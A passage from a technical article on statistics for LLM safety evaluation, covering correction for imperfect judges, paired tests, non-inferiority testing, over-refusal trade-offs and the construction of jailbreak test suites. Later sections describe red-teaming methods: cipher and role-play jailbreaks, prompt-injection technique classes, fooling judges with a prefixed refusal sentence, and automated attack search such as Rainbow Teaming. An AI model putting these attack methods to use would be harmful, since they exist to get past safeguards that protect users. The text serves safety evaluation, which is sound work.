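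$$S^2 = \frac{L'(1-L')}{n} + L^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1} + (1-L)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0}.$$

The first term covers uncertainty from the choice of the 400 requests, and the other two cover uncertainty about the judge. Here $S$ is 1.8 percentage points. To keep the risk of wrongly approving a model at about 5%, the developer approves it only if its flagged rate is below $L' - 1.645S$, or 7.8%. The new version's flagged rate is 7.0%, so it passes.

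If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, the threshold would be 8.2%. The difference is small because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 400 requests. With unlimited judged responses, the threshold would rise to 10.8% for known error rates but only to 9.2% for estimated ones. Feng and colleagues call the loss from estimating the rates the "Oracle Gap" and prove that the test always has less power with estimated rates, meaning a lower chance of approving a model that really is below the limit. More human labels reduce the gap, and reliable prior knowledge about the judge, such as an upper limit on its FPR, can also help.

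Another option is to ignore the judge and test the human labels alone. Feng and colleagues show that, for large samples, the judge improves the test only if

$$(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2 > \frac{1}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\left[L^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{\alpha} + (1-L)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{1-\alpha}\right].$$

This comparison assumes that the human-labelled responses are a random sample of the ones under test. With a true ASR of 5.7% and a limit of 10%, the left side is 0.77 and the right side is 0.61, so the judge helps. With a true ASR of 1% and a limit of 2%, the right side is 2.3, so the human labels do better on their own. A safer model therefore requires a more accurate judge. In the second case, a judge with a TPR of 90% would need an FPR below about 0.5% to be worth using.

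Lee and colleagues made a similar comparison for estimates. None of the seven judges they tested improved on human labels alone for Chatbot Arena's pairs of answers, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. Harmful compliance is probably easier to judge than which of two answers people prefer, but it is also much rarer, which makes a judge less useful.

Feng and colleagues' theorem limits the risk of approving an unsafe model to 5% plus error terms, which shrink with the square root of the sample sizes, including the number of harmful calibration responses. They call this a finite-sample guarantee, but the error terms can be large when there are few harmful responses. If the calibration set has only five and the judge flags them all, the estimated true positive rate (TPR) is 100% and its variance term is zero, even though the real TPR could be 60%. Overestimating the TPR raises the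 threshold and makes it easier for an unsafe model to pass. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may fail for very small calibration sets and rare failures, and suggest Clopper-Pearson bounds as a possible remedy.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the measured rate without estimating the judge's true or false positive rate. People label a random sample of the responses under test, and the evaluator subtracts the judge's net error on that sample. If the judge flags 14 of 200 sampled responses and people find 11 harmful, the judge's rate is 1.5 percentage points too high. If the judge flags 7.0% of all responses in the test, the corrected rate is 5.5%.

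A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

$$\hat\alpha = \hat h + \lambda\,(\hat q - \hat q_{\text{sample}}),$$

where $\hat h$ is the harmful share according to people and $\hat q_{\text{sample}}$ is the share that the judge flags in the same sample. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ estimates the value with the smallest variance, so a poor judge does little damage.

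Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples, if the labelled responses are a random subset. Their formulas give these standard errors, in percentage points, for 200 human labels, unlimited judged responses, and a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%:

| Method | True ASR of 5.7% | True ASR of 1% |
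|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| PPI | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| PPI++ | 1.0 | 0.6 |

When 5.7% of responses are harmful, every correction beats using the human labels alone, but at 1% only PPI++ does, and only slightly. The right-hand column is a rough guide, since 200 responses would contain only about two harmful ones. In Feng and colleagues' experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and a chat model's responses, PPI methods also usually had more power than the test Feng and colleagues proposed, particularly with poor judges.

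However, the developer learns less about the judge from PPI, because it measures only the net error. At a true ASR of 5.7%, a judge that misses a third of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones has a net error of almost zero. The developer might conclude that the judge is excellent, even though it would overstate a safer model's ASR and understate a less safe one's. Estimating TPR and FPR separately would reveal both kinds of error and help the developer choose between judges.

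PPI also needs a calibration sample with the same share of harmful responses as the test. In the developer's calibration set of 250, people found 50 harmful responses and the judge flagged 49. PPI would therefore add 0.4 points and raise the 7.0% to 7.4%, whereas Rogan-Gladen gives 5.7%. Missed responses nearly offset false alarms in the calibration set because 20% of it is harmful, but false alarms outnumber missed responses in the test, where the harmful share is smaller. Lee and colleagues found in simulations that PPI became biased when the harmful share changed in this way, while Rogan-Gladen did not as long as TPR and FPR stayed the same.

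### When error rates do not carry over

A judge's TPR and FPR often change from one dataset to another. The HarmBench classifier had a TPR of 97% and an FPR of 16% in Gao's study. In Wan and colleagues' study, it missed 21 of 48 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 6 harmless ones, for a TPR of 56% and an FPR of 0.6%. Correcting Wan and colleagues' measured ASR of 3.2% with Gao's error rates gives an impossible −16%, whereas the ASR based on human labels was 4.6%.

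Some of this difference comes from the definition of harm. Wan and colleagues had a single annotator, who required fake news to be plausible enough to do damage but counted hacking instructions as harmful even if they wouldn't work. Gao used the majority vote of three people. Calibration labels from a published dataset may therefore use a different success criterion from the one in the developer's record.

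An attack can also change the judge's error rates. Gao added a sentence of refusal to the start of harmful responses that the judges had flagged correctly. This reversed between 39% and 88% of the chat models' verdicts, but only 0.4% of the HarmBench classifier's. If an attack made a model refuse first and then comply, a chat-model judge like these would miss many of its successes. But when Gao used the classifier's weights to search for misleading suffixes, he reversed 21 of 30 correct verdicts.

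In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that a judge had flagged as harmful, from five attacks on four models. People found only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges were right only slightly more than half the time on average. The title overstates this result, because one judge had already misclassified every harmless response in the set, and the set contained few ordinary refusals, which are much easier to classify. Because people labelled only flagged responses, the data also can't be used to estimate the TPR or FPR of the judge that flagged them. Judge accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. On plain requests, for example, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for a Llama model and 58% for a Gemma model.

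For a fairly safe model, an accurate FPR matters more than an accurate TPR. If the judge's FPR on the new version were 1% instead of 2%, the corrected ASR would be 6.7% instead of 5.7%, and if the FPR were 3%, it would be 4.6%. Lowering the TPR from 90% to 80% would raise the corrected ASR only from 5.7% to 6.4%.

### Choosing responses for people to label

The developer could have people read all 400 responses per version. A judge is more useful for the 8,000 responses to attack variants, of which it flagged 1,200, or 15%. The human labels should come from these same responses, so that the model, attacks and settings match. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each model and attack method.

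If people label only flagged responses, the developer learns nothing about what the judge missed. A better design takes random samples of both groups. Suppose people label 200 flagged responses and find 170 harmful (85%), then label 400 unflagged ones and find 8 harmful (2%). Weighting each group by its share of the test gives

$$0.15 \times 85\% + 0.85 \times 2\% = 14.5\%.$$

Most of the sampling error comes from the unflagged group because it makes up 85% of the test, even though it got twice as many labels as the flagged group. The calculation needs no error rates from other data. But the developer can't calculate the TPR directly from the 600 labels, because they cover a much larger fraction of the flagged responses than of the unflagged ones. The judge flagged 170 of the 178 harmful responses in the sample, or 96%, but scaling each group up to its share of the full 8,000 responses gives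 a TPR of about 88%.

For a very safe model, random sampling finds too few harmful responses to estimate the TPR. At a true ASR of 1%, people would have to label about 5,000 responses to find 50 harmful ones. The developer can add harmful responses from older versions or more successful attacks, as in the set of 250. The Rogan-Gladen correction still works with the higher share of harmful responses, but the developer must assume that the judge detects the added responses as well as it would detect the new version's failures. It helps to check how the result changes under a lower TPR.

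When the developer can choose how many labels of each type to collect, Lee and colleagues' formula for the narrowest interval gives about six harmless responses per harmful one in the example. Calibration labels should also be separate from any used to select the judge, or the chosen judge's error rates will look lower than they are.

A clearer success criterion can reduce errors before any correction. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave evaluators specific guidelines for each harmful question, which cut the variance between evaluators by at least 76%. But Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong, so a second automated judge can't replace human labels.

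Human labellers also make mistakes. Gao had two annotators check 80 of the altered responses. They disagreed on five, and in two of those the added refusal had misled one of the annotators. Labellers should read the whole response without seeing the judge's verdict. At least two people should label some of the same responses so that the developer can report how often they disagree.

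## Testing whether two models or versions differ

The old version complied with 40 of the 400 requests and the new one with 28. If each version had faced its own random sample of 400 requests, the developer could compare the two rates as independent proportions. With no real difference between the versions, the best estimate of their shared rate would be 68 in 800, or 8.5%, and the standard error of the difference would be

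$$\sqrt{0.085 \times 0.915 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{400}+\tfrac{1}{400}\right)} = 1.97 \text{ percentage points.}$$

The 3-point fall is 1.52 times this standard error, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.13. On this analysis, the fall could easily be due to chance, but the analysis does not account for both versions having answered the same 400 requests.

### Pairing the results by request

Lining up the two verdicts on each request gives this table:

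| | New version complied | New version did not |
|---|---|---|
| Old version complied | 22 | 18 |
| Old version did not | 6 | 354 |

On 376 requests the verdict stayed the same, so these requests don't favour either version. The other 24 changed: the new version fixed 18 failures and introduced 6. If the two versions had the same true rate, a changed verdict would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 is

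$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{6}\binom{24}{k}\left(\tfrac12\right)^{24} = 0.023.$$

This is the exact McNemar test, and by the usual convention its result is significant.

Pairing helps because similar models tend to fail on the same requests, so much of the noise from the choice of requests cancels. With rates of 10% and 7% and no tendency to fail on the same requests, about 62 of the 400 verdicts would have differed between versions. Only 24 did, so there was less noise for the 12 net fixes to stand out from. The two totals alone don't determine the p-value:

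| Fixed | Newly failing | Exact McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.0005 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.023 |
| 30 | 18 | 0.11 |
| 40 | 28 | 0.18 |

Every row has 40 failures for the old version and 28 for the new.

Some of the 24 changes probably come from randomness in the responses. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, point out that verdicts also flip when the model hasn't changed. The test allows for this because random flips are equally likely in both directions. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version to check whether a model got worse after engineers made it cheaper to run. A one-sided test of the developer's claim would give a p-value of 0.011, but the developer would have to choose that test before seeing which way the results went.

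The choice between versions of the test can decide a borderline case. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared two models that differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The p-value was 0.049 with the usual large-sample approximation to McNemar's test and 0.054 with the exact test. In his simulations with 500 items, the exact test was slightly conservative, with a typical power of 76% where the approximation had 79%. (Power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size.)

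A paired test needs a verdict for every request, labeled by request. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept the individual results for each condition of its experiment but didn't link them across conditions, which ruled out a McNemar test. Pairing also works for two conditions of a single model, as in *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which applies the exact test to refusals of the same 100 prompts in English and Somali. The two models or conditions in any comparison need the same number of attempts and a judge that treats them alike.

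### An interval for the difference

A p-value doesn't tell the developer how large the improvement is. For that, Miller recommends calculating a difference for each request and treating the differences as the data. Let $d_i$ be the old version's result on request $i$ minus the new version's, so that it is 1 for a fix, −1 for a new failure and 0 otherwise. With average $\bar d$,

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

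For the two versions, the standard error is 1.2 points, compared with nearly 2 for independent samples. The 95% interval for the fall is 0.6 to 5.4 points. The new version is probably safer on requests like these, but the improvement could be very small. The formula also works when $d_i$ is a difference between two averages, so it can be used for tests with several responses per request.

If the data are the 8,000 prompts, with 20 variants of each request, the differences come in clusters. For item $i$ in cluster $c$ and $N$ items in all, Miller's formula becomes

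$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired, clustered}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_c\sum_i\sum_j (d_{ic}-\bar d)(d_{jc}-\bar d)}.$$

A McNemar test on 8,000 pairs would ignore how the pairs are clustered. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports a pooled McNemar test only as a check and bases its conclusions on an analysis clustered by harmful behaviour.

Clustering matters here if it occurs in the *differences* between the two models' results, and these can also cluster by topic. Kotawala compared two models 6.6 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. If the questions were treated as independent, 432 would be enough to detect a gap that size reliably. Accounting for clustering by subject raised the number to 13,621, because much of the gap came from particular subjects. That figure is rough, since there were only 14 clusters,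 but a safety update could easily have the same pattern. If nearly all of the 18 fixes were fraud requests, the result would be weak evidence of how the new version handles other kinds of harm.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that does most of these calculations from a table with one row per response. Its `compare` function offers McNemar's test and two resampling tests, and adds a bootstrap interval for the paired difference. For McNemar's test, it uses the exact version when fewer than 25 verdicts changed, as with the developer's 24. For the 8,000 prompts, the developer can average the 20 results for each request and use `compare` to run one of the resampling tests on the 400 averages per version.

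### Overlapping intervals

Checking whether two models' confidence intervals overlap is a common way to compare them, but it can miss a significant difference. The 95% Wilson interval is 7.4% to 13.3% for the old version and 4.9% to 9.9% for the new one. These intervals overlap substantially, yet the difference is significant in the paired test.

The mismatch has two causes. Separate intervals don't account for pairing, and even with independent samples, requiring the intervals not to overlap is much stricter than testing the difference at the 5% level. If two equally wide 95% intervals just touch, the rates are $2 \times 1.96$ standard errors apart. The standard error of the *difference* is only $\sqrt2$ times as large as each individual one, so the difference is 2.77 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.006.

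In an example from Kübler and colleagues, compressing part of a Llama model's working memory and computation lowered its accuracy by 0.79 points across several tests. Treating the two accuracy estimates as independent made the drop hard to distinguish from noise, but a paired test gave a p-value of 0.00002.

### How many requests a comparison needs

Before running the test, the developer should decide what difference would matter and work out how many requests it takes to detect it. For a true difference $\delta$ between rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, a 5% two-sided test has 80% power with about

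$$n_{\text{unpaired}} = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{\delta^2}, \qquad n_{\text{paired}} = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(f-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

requests per model, where $f$ is the share of requests that change verdict. The table assumes that the old version's rate is 10% and $f$ is 6%:

| New version's rate | Requests per model, unpaired | Requests, paired |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 430 | 180 |
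| 7% | 1,350 | 520 |
| 8% | 3,210 | 1,170 |
| 9% | 13,490 | 4,700 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of requests needed. With 400 requests, a paired test gave the developer about a 69% chance of detecting a true fall from 10% to 7%, but an unpaired test gave only a 33% chance.

The paired figures depend heavily on $f$, which the developer must estimate from a pilot run or earlier releases. If 10% of requests changed verdict instead of 6%, detecting the 3-point fall would take about 860 requests. Across 40 model comparisons on four public ability tests, Kotawala found that an unpaired design would need a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. He attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's own sample-size formula is paired. The default power calculation in evalci also assumes independent samples, so it would give about 1,350 requests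 here. Its simulation option allows for correlation between models.

Sampling more than one answer per question also makes smaller differences detectable. In an example of Miller's with 198 questions, going from 1 answer per question to 10 reduces the smallest difference detectable with 80% power from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Small sets of safety tests can miss large changes. Kaplan used 35 harmful requests from HarmBench and could reliably detect only shifts of 11 to 23 points. He calculates that detecting a much smaller difference, between misbehaviour rates of 0.4% and 0.9%, takes about 4,000 independent replies per model.

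Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by removing items that are unlikely to flip, since they add almost nothing to the comparison. They cut MMLU-Pro nearly in half this way and kept most of the flips. Removing items is riskier in a safety test, because a new weakness may appear on requests that every earlier version refused.

The difference in the formula should be the smallest one that matters, not the observed one. Kotawala calculates how many questions it would take to detect each observed gap, and calls a gap unresolved if the test had fewer. Of his 40 comparisons, 11 were unresolved, including every gap of 2 points or less. But he acknowledges that for a single pair this measure contains the same information as the p-value. Its cut-off corresponds to a p-value of about 0.005, so an "unresolved" gap can still be significant at the usual level.

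### Many models, categories and attacks

If the developer runs independent tests for a difference in each of ten harm categories and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is up to $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction) keeps the chance of *any* false positive below 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer differences. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes how the evaluator sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $i$-th with $0.05/(m-i+1)$, stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold.

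The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, a weaker criterion defined as the expected share of false positives among the differences declared significant. The evaluator finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th smallest of the $m$ p-values is at most $0.05\,i/m$, then declares the differences with the $i$ smallest p-values significant.

*Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, gives a convenient example with six tests:

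| p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 0.011 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 0.19 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 0.52 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 0.62 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 0.72 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Only the first result passes Holm, while the first two pass Benjamini-Hochberg.

Holm suits a short list of public claims, where a single false one would be embarrassing or dangerous. Benjamini-Hochberg is better for screening hundreds of combinations of attack and harm category to decide which to investigate, since a few false leads do little harm. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which looks for unusual treatment of combinations of personal attributes, tried both methods on data with planted effects. Benjamini-Hochberg found more of the planted effects, but a much larger share of its findings were false.

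Corrections designed to prevent false claims of improvement can also hide new failures. With 40 requests in each of ten categories, Holm's first threshold is 0.005. Suppose the new version newly fails on 8 fraud requests and fixes none. The failure rate for fraud rises by 20 points, but the exact McNemar p-value is 0.008, which is above the threshold. A developer looking for regressions should investigate a result like this anyway, ideally with fresh fraud requests. Retesting also corrects the exaggeration that comes from picking the largest of many effects. Kaplan first saw a drop of about 18 points in one of seven traits he had screened, but the drop was 12 points on new questions.

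Chandrahas used evalci to compare published scores for nine models on MMLU. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after a Holm correction for all 36 possible pairs. Before the correction, their p-values were roughly 0.02 to 0.03. Only the overall scores were public, so he had to use an unpaired test, and a paired one might well have found some of these three gaps significant.

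Ordinary 95% intervals aren't corrected for multiple comparisons. In a pilot for *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), translating part of a harmful request was associated with an 8.8-point difference in refusals. The interval, 3.3 to 14.8 points, excluded zero, but the Holm-adjusted p-value over 58 tests was 0.059, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

The evaluator also has to decide which tests to correct together as a family. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which examines a test of whether models give in to users, found that one result was significant after the Holm correction when the family included only the main hypotheses, but not when it included every contrast in the paper. The paper leaves out repeats and robustness checks, and there is a good argument for doing so. But a developer who chooses the family after seeing the p-values can pick the one that gives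 the result they want, so the family should be specified in the plan written before the run.

### Showing that a model is no less safe

Now suppose the developer makes the new version cheaper to run and wants to show that it is still as safe. The cheaper version complies with 32 requests instead of 28, with 10 new failures and 6 fixes. The exact McNemar p-value is 0.45, so the increase in failures is not significant. However, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 1 percentage point to a rise of 3, and a 3-point rise would mean over 40% more failures. A smaller test would have been even less likely to find a significant increase, so the lack of one does not show that the cheaper version is as safe.

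A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The developer first chooses a margin $m$, the largest increase that would be acceptable. The null hypothesis is that the true increase is at least $m$, and the developer rejects it only if

$$\text{observed increase} + 1.645 \times \text{SE}_{\text{paired}} < m.$$

Here the left side is 2.6 points, so with a margin of 2 points, the developer hasn't shown that the cheaper version is acceptably safe. An equivalence test also rules out a *decrease* of $m$ or more. It consists of two one-sided tests (TOST), and the model passes if the 90% interval for the change lies entirely between $-m$ and $m$. A non-inferiority test is usually the right choice for a safety claim, because a decrease in failures isn't a problem.

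If the true change in the overall rate is zero but 4% of individual requests change verdict, a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin needs about 620 requests for 80% power, and an equivalence test needs about 860. Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples both numbers. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) includes tables of sample sizes for equivalence tests, but its formula gives 80% power only for the one-sided non-inferiority test, so its sample sizes should be about 39% higher.

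Singh's main finding doesn't depend on that formula. He audited 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none stated in advance how small a difference would count as equivalent. He also collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models from public records, and in about 71% of them the data could neither detect a difference nor establish equivalence within 2 points. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 comparisons, but they got different questions right in 128 of those. An unchanged attack success rate could similarly hide a dozen fixes and a dozen new failures, and the new ones might be worse. The developer should report both counts and read the new failures.

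A difference can be statistically significant and still fall within the margin for equivalence. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether six models stayed safe when software called a scaffold let them work in several steps. He registered a margin of 2 points before collecting the data. One scaffold lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, which was significant after a Holm correction (p = 0.017) but within the margin. He describes equivalence testing as a way to separate "no evidence of harm" from "evidence of no harm". Equivalence on average would not show that each model was unaffected, however. Under another scaffold, one model lost 16.8 points on a test of resistance to flattery while another gained 18.8.

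Evaluators have to choose the margin before the run, based on how much harm they judge acceptable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates the smallest margin that each of its results would have passed, and calls these exclusion bounds rather than demonstrations of equivalence. Similarly, the developer can say "we can rule out an increase of 2.6 points or more", but not "the model passed with a margin of 2.6 points", because that figure was calculated from the results.

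A margin in percentage points also allows a larger relative increase when the failure rate is low. A 2-point margin would let a 7% rate rise by less than a third, but a 0.5% rate could rise fivefold, to 2.5%. Small increases can also add up over many releases. If each of five successive updates is allowed to be 2 points worse than the version before it, the last could be 10 points worse than the original model. Comparing every release with the same reference version prevents this, as does a fixed upper limit on the failure rate.

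### Comparing safety and over-refusal together

A model can become safer simply by refusing more of everything. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained a Llama model on different numbers of safety examples. When the examples contained only a statement of refusal, going from 256 to 1,024 examples reduced compliance with one set of harmful requests from 3% to 1%, but it also halved compliance with harmless requests that look dangerous, from 48% to 24%. When the examples gave only the reasons for refusing, compliance with the harmful requests was 2% with 256 examples and 3% with 1,024, and compliance with the harmless requests was 71% at both sizes. A comparison based only on the harmful requests would have favored training on 1,024 refusal statements, even though that model complied with far fewer of the harmless requests.

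The developer's full claim is therefore that the new version complies with fewer harmful requests and doesn't refuse noticeably more harmless ones. This calls for a test of improvement on the first and a non-inferiority test on the second. Suppose the developer also sends 400 harmless requests, of which the old version refuses 24 and the new one 30. The new version refuses 14 that the old one answered and answers 8 that the old one refused. The increase of 1.5 points is not significant (p = 0.29), but its upper bound is 3.4 points, which exceeds a non-inferiority margin of 2 points. With that margin, the developer can claim that harmful compliance fell but can't rule out a noticeable rise in refusals of harmless requests.

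Because the claim requires both tests to succeed, the chance of making it wrongly is at most 5% without a correction for multiple comparisons. Requiring both also lowers power. If each test has 80% power and they are independent, both succeed only 64% of the time, so the developer should plan for about 90% power in each. Combining the two rates into one score would avoid the second test, but the developer would have to decide how many wrongly refused users count as much as one harmful answer.

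Beyer and colleagues applied this reasoning to a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues, which reported that OpenAI's o1 improved on existing models in both respects. They compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the paper's two public test sets, reading the approximate counts off a chart:

| Test | o1 correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet correct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT (harmful requests) | 274 of 313 | 247 of 313 | 0.004 |
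| XSTest (harmless requests) | 232 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 0.12 |

Only the first difference is significant, so the public data alone don't support the joint claim. The first result also depended on the automated judge. According to human labels in the same paper, o1 handled 92% of the StrongREJECT requests correctly and Claude 90%, which gives a p-value of 0.38. Beyer and colleagues stress that the paper's overall finding remains well supported, but only because OpenAI also tested the models on larger internal datasets. Outside researchers usually have only the public datasets.

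Beyer and colleagues used unpaired tests, though both models answered the same prompts. They could hardly have used paired ones, because the chart doesn't show which prompts each model got wrong. On XSTest, o1 made 18 errors and Claude made 28. If both models got at least 13 of the same prompts wrong, an exact McNemar test would have given a p-value below 0.05.

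## Building a test suite from many kinds of attack

A paired test compares two versions only on the attacks in the suite, and the choice of attacks can change the result more than any of the corrections so far. Suppose role-play attacks succeed on 30% of requests and all other attacks on 5%. The same model would then have an average ASR of 22.5% if 14 of the developer's 20 variants used role-play, but about 9% if only 3 did.

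In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) observe that widely publicised styles such as role-play dominate informal collections of attacks, while less visible techniques get few entries. Each of these techniques may be rare, but there are many of them, and an attacker needs only one that works.

### Drawing up a grid

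A developer can find gaps in coverage with a grid whose axes are harm category, attack family, language and number of turns. Each combination is a cell. Ten harm categories, eight attack families, five languages and two conversation lengths (one message or several) make 800 cells, so 8,000 prompts spread evenly would put ten in each. That is far too few to measure the attack success rate in a single cell, since even if the model refuses all ten, the one-sided 95% upper bound on that rate is 26%. But each attack family would have 1,000 prompts, enough for a useful estimate if they come from many different requests.

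Harm categories describe what could go wrong and attack families describe how someone tries to cause it, so the two need separate axes. If "hate speech" and "role-play" were entries in one list, a role-play request for hate speech would belong to both.

For the attack axis, Maple and colleagues propose that evaluators sort attacks by mechanism, divide each category by a single criterion, and define every category by prompts that someone can run. Each prompt should go in only one category, because counting a prompt twice inflates the apparent coverage. Their taxonomy leaves out multi-turn and multilingual attacks, so the developer would have to add those axes.

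The one-category rule is hard to apply to real attacks because they often combine several techniques. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) studies prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads. This threat differs from a user's harmful request but shares many of the same techniques. The paper sorts 34 techniques into six classes by what the attacker manipulates: whether the text reads as an instruction, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason it gives to comply, the situation it sets up, or the form of the response. The median hand-collected injection combined three techniques from two classes. A reasonable compromise is to assign each variant one main family for quotas and record all its techniques separately.

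### Where the attacks come from

No single source fills the grid evenly:

| Source | What it finds | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published attacks | Known techniques, with earlier results for comparison | Recent attacks, and ones nobody wrote up |
| Expert red teams | Attacks that take skill and persistence | Techniques outside the team's experience |
| Bug bounties | Attacks on deployed systems, from many independent people | Harms and techniques the bounty doesn't pay for |
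| User conversations | What people really try, and how often | Attacks that the developer's monitoring didn't notice |
| Combining known techniques | Interactions between techniques, in huge numbers | New techniques |
| Automated search | Wordings, and sometimes ideas, that nobody had written | Failures that the judge doesn't recognise |

Published attacks are the easiest to collect. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) assembled 18 of them in *TeleAI-Safety*, added one of their own, and provided 342 harmful requests in 12 risk categories to run them on. However, model providers read the same papers and can defend against the attacks in them. Maple and colleagues also searched code repositories and online lists, because several influential jailbreaks had appeared there before they were formally published.

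For *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty programme, expert red-teamers at the UK and US AI safety institutes, and the academic literature. Most came from experienced people attacking deployed safeguards. Nineteen use ciphers to disguise the request and the answer, and the other nine use techniques such as role-play, prompt injection and adversarial suffixes. Attackers facing a classifier that reads every message have an obvious reason to use a cipher, so the high share of ciphers probably reflects the defences these people faced.

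Zhu and colleagues' selection of jailbreaks suits their purpose, which was to measure how much ability a model loses under a jailbreak. As a test suite, though, it would give ciphers 68% of the weight in an average, making weaker models look safer than they are. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance under the jailbreaks, compared with 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting, partly because Haiku couldn't decode some of the ciphers. A model that can't read a request won't comply with it, but this inability isn't a safety feature, and the next version may read the request easily.

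Records of real attacks can correct some of this imbalance. Damianakis and Psounis report that obfuscation, social engineering and fake message structure were far more common in attacks on a live defence than in curated datasets, and that the usual agent benchmarks covered only two to four of the six classes. A developer's logs would also show how common each technique is, but they contain only what users have tried, and many entries will be copies of whatever jailbreak was circulating at the time.

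Combining known techniques produces far more variants than any of these sources. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started with 67 building blocks. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, 21 strengthen an attack (by adding a persona, for example), 17 transform the text or convert it to another medium, and 6 are follow-up messages. They can be combined in over 100 million valid ways. Most of the building blocks are adapted from public attacks, which the team rewrote because they expected providers to have patched the exact public wordings.

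They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that experts had put together, and called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert-guided combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
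| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The experts' combinations succeeded about 12 times as often as random ones against Grok and 26 times as often against Gemini. The experts concentrated on a few effective building blocks, so their combinations broke the models more often but covered fewer techniques. Random and expert combinations tended to do well in the same domains (a rank correlation of 0.93), so Timm and colleagues conclude that expert guidance made attacks on the same weak points more effective. That conclusion is reasonable for these attacks, but both sets used the same 67 building blocks, so neither could have revealed a weakness to anything else.

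The zeros also don't rule out universal jailbreaks. If the 1,000 combinations were a simple random sample, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the share that are universal jailbreaks, which is 300,000 combinations in a space of 100 million.

### Searching for new attacks

An automated search normally has one language model write attacks, sends them to the target model, and uses a judge's verdicts to decide what to try next. A search that only maximises the attack success rate soon settles on whatever worked first. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from ASPIRE, another tool for attacking agents. A search that only refined existing attacks had a higher attack success rate than one that only explored (45.5% against 40.0%), but it found fewer distinct vulnerabilities (24 against 81).

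Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues published in 2024, prevents this with an archive. The archive is a grid of risk category against attack style, and each cell holds the best prompt found so far for that combination. The search repeats four steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the archive and a cell to aim for.
2. Have a language model rewrite the prompt to fit the cell's risk category and style.
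3. Send the result to the target model.
4. Keep the new prompt if a judge finds the response more harmful than the one from the cell's current prompt.

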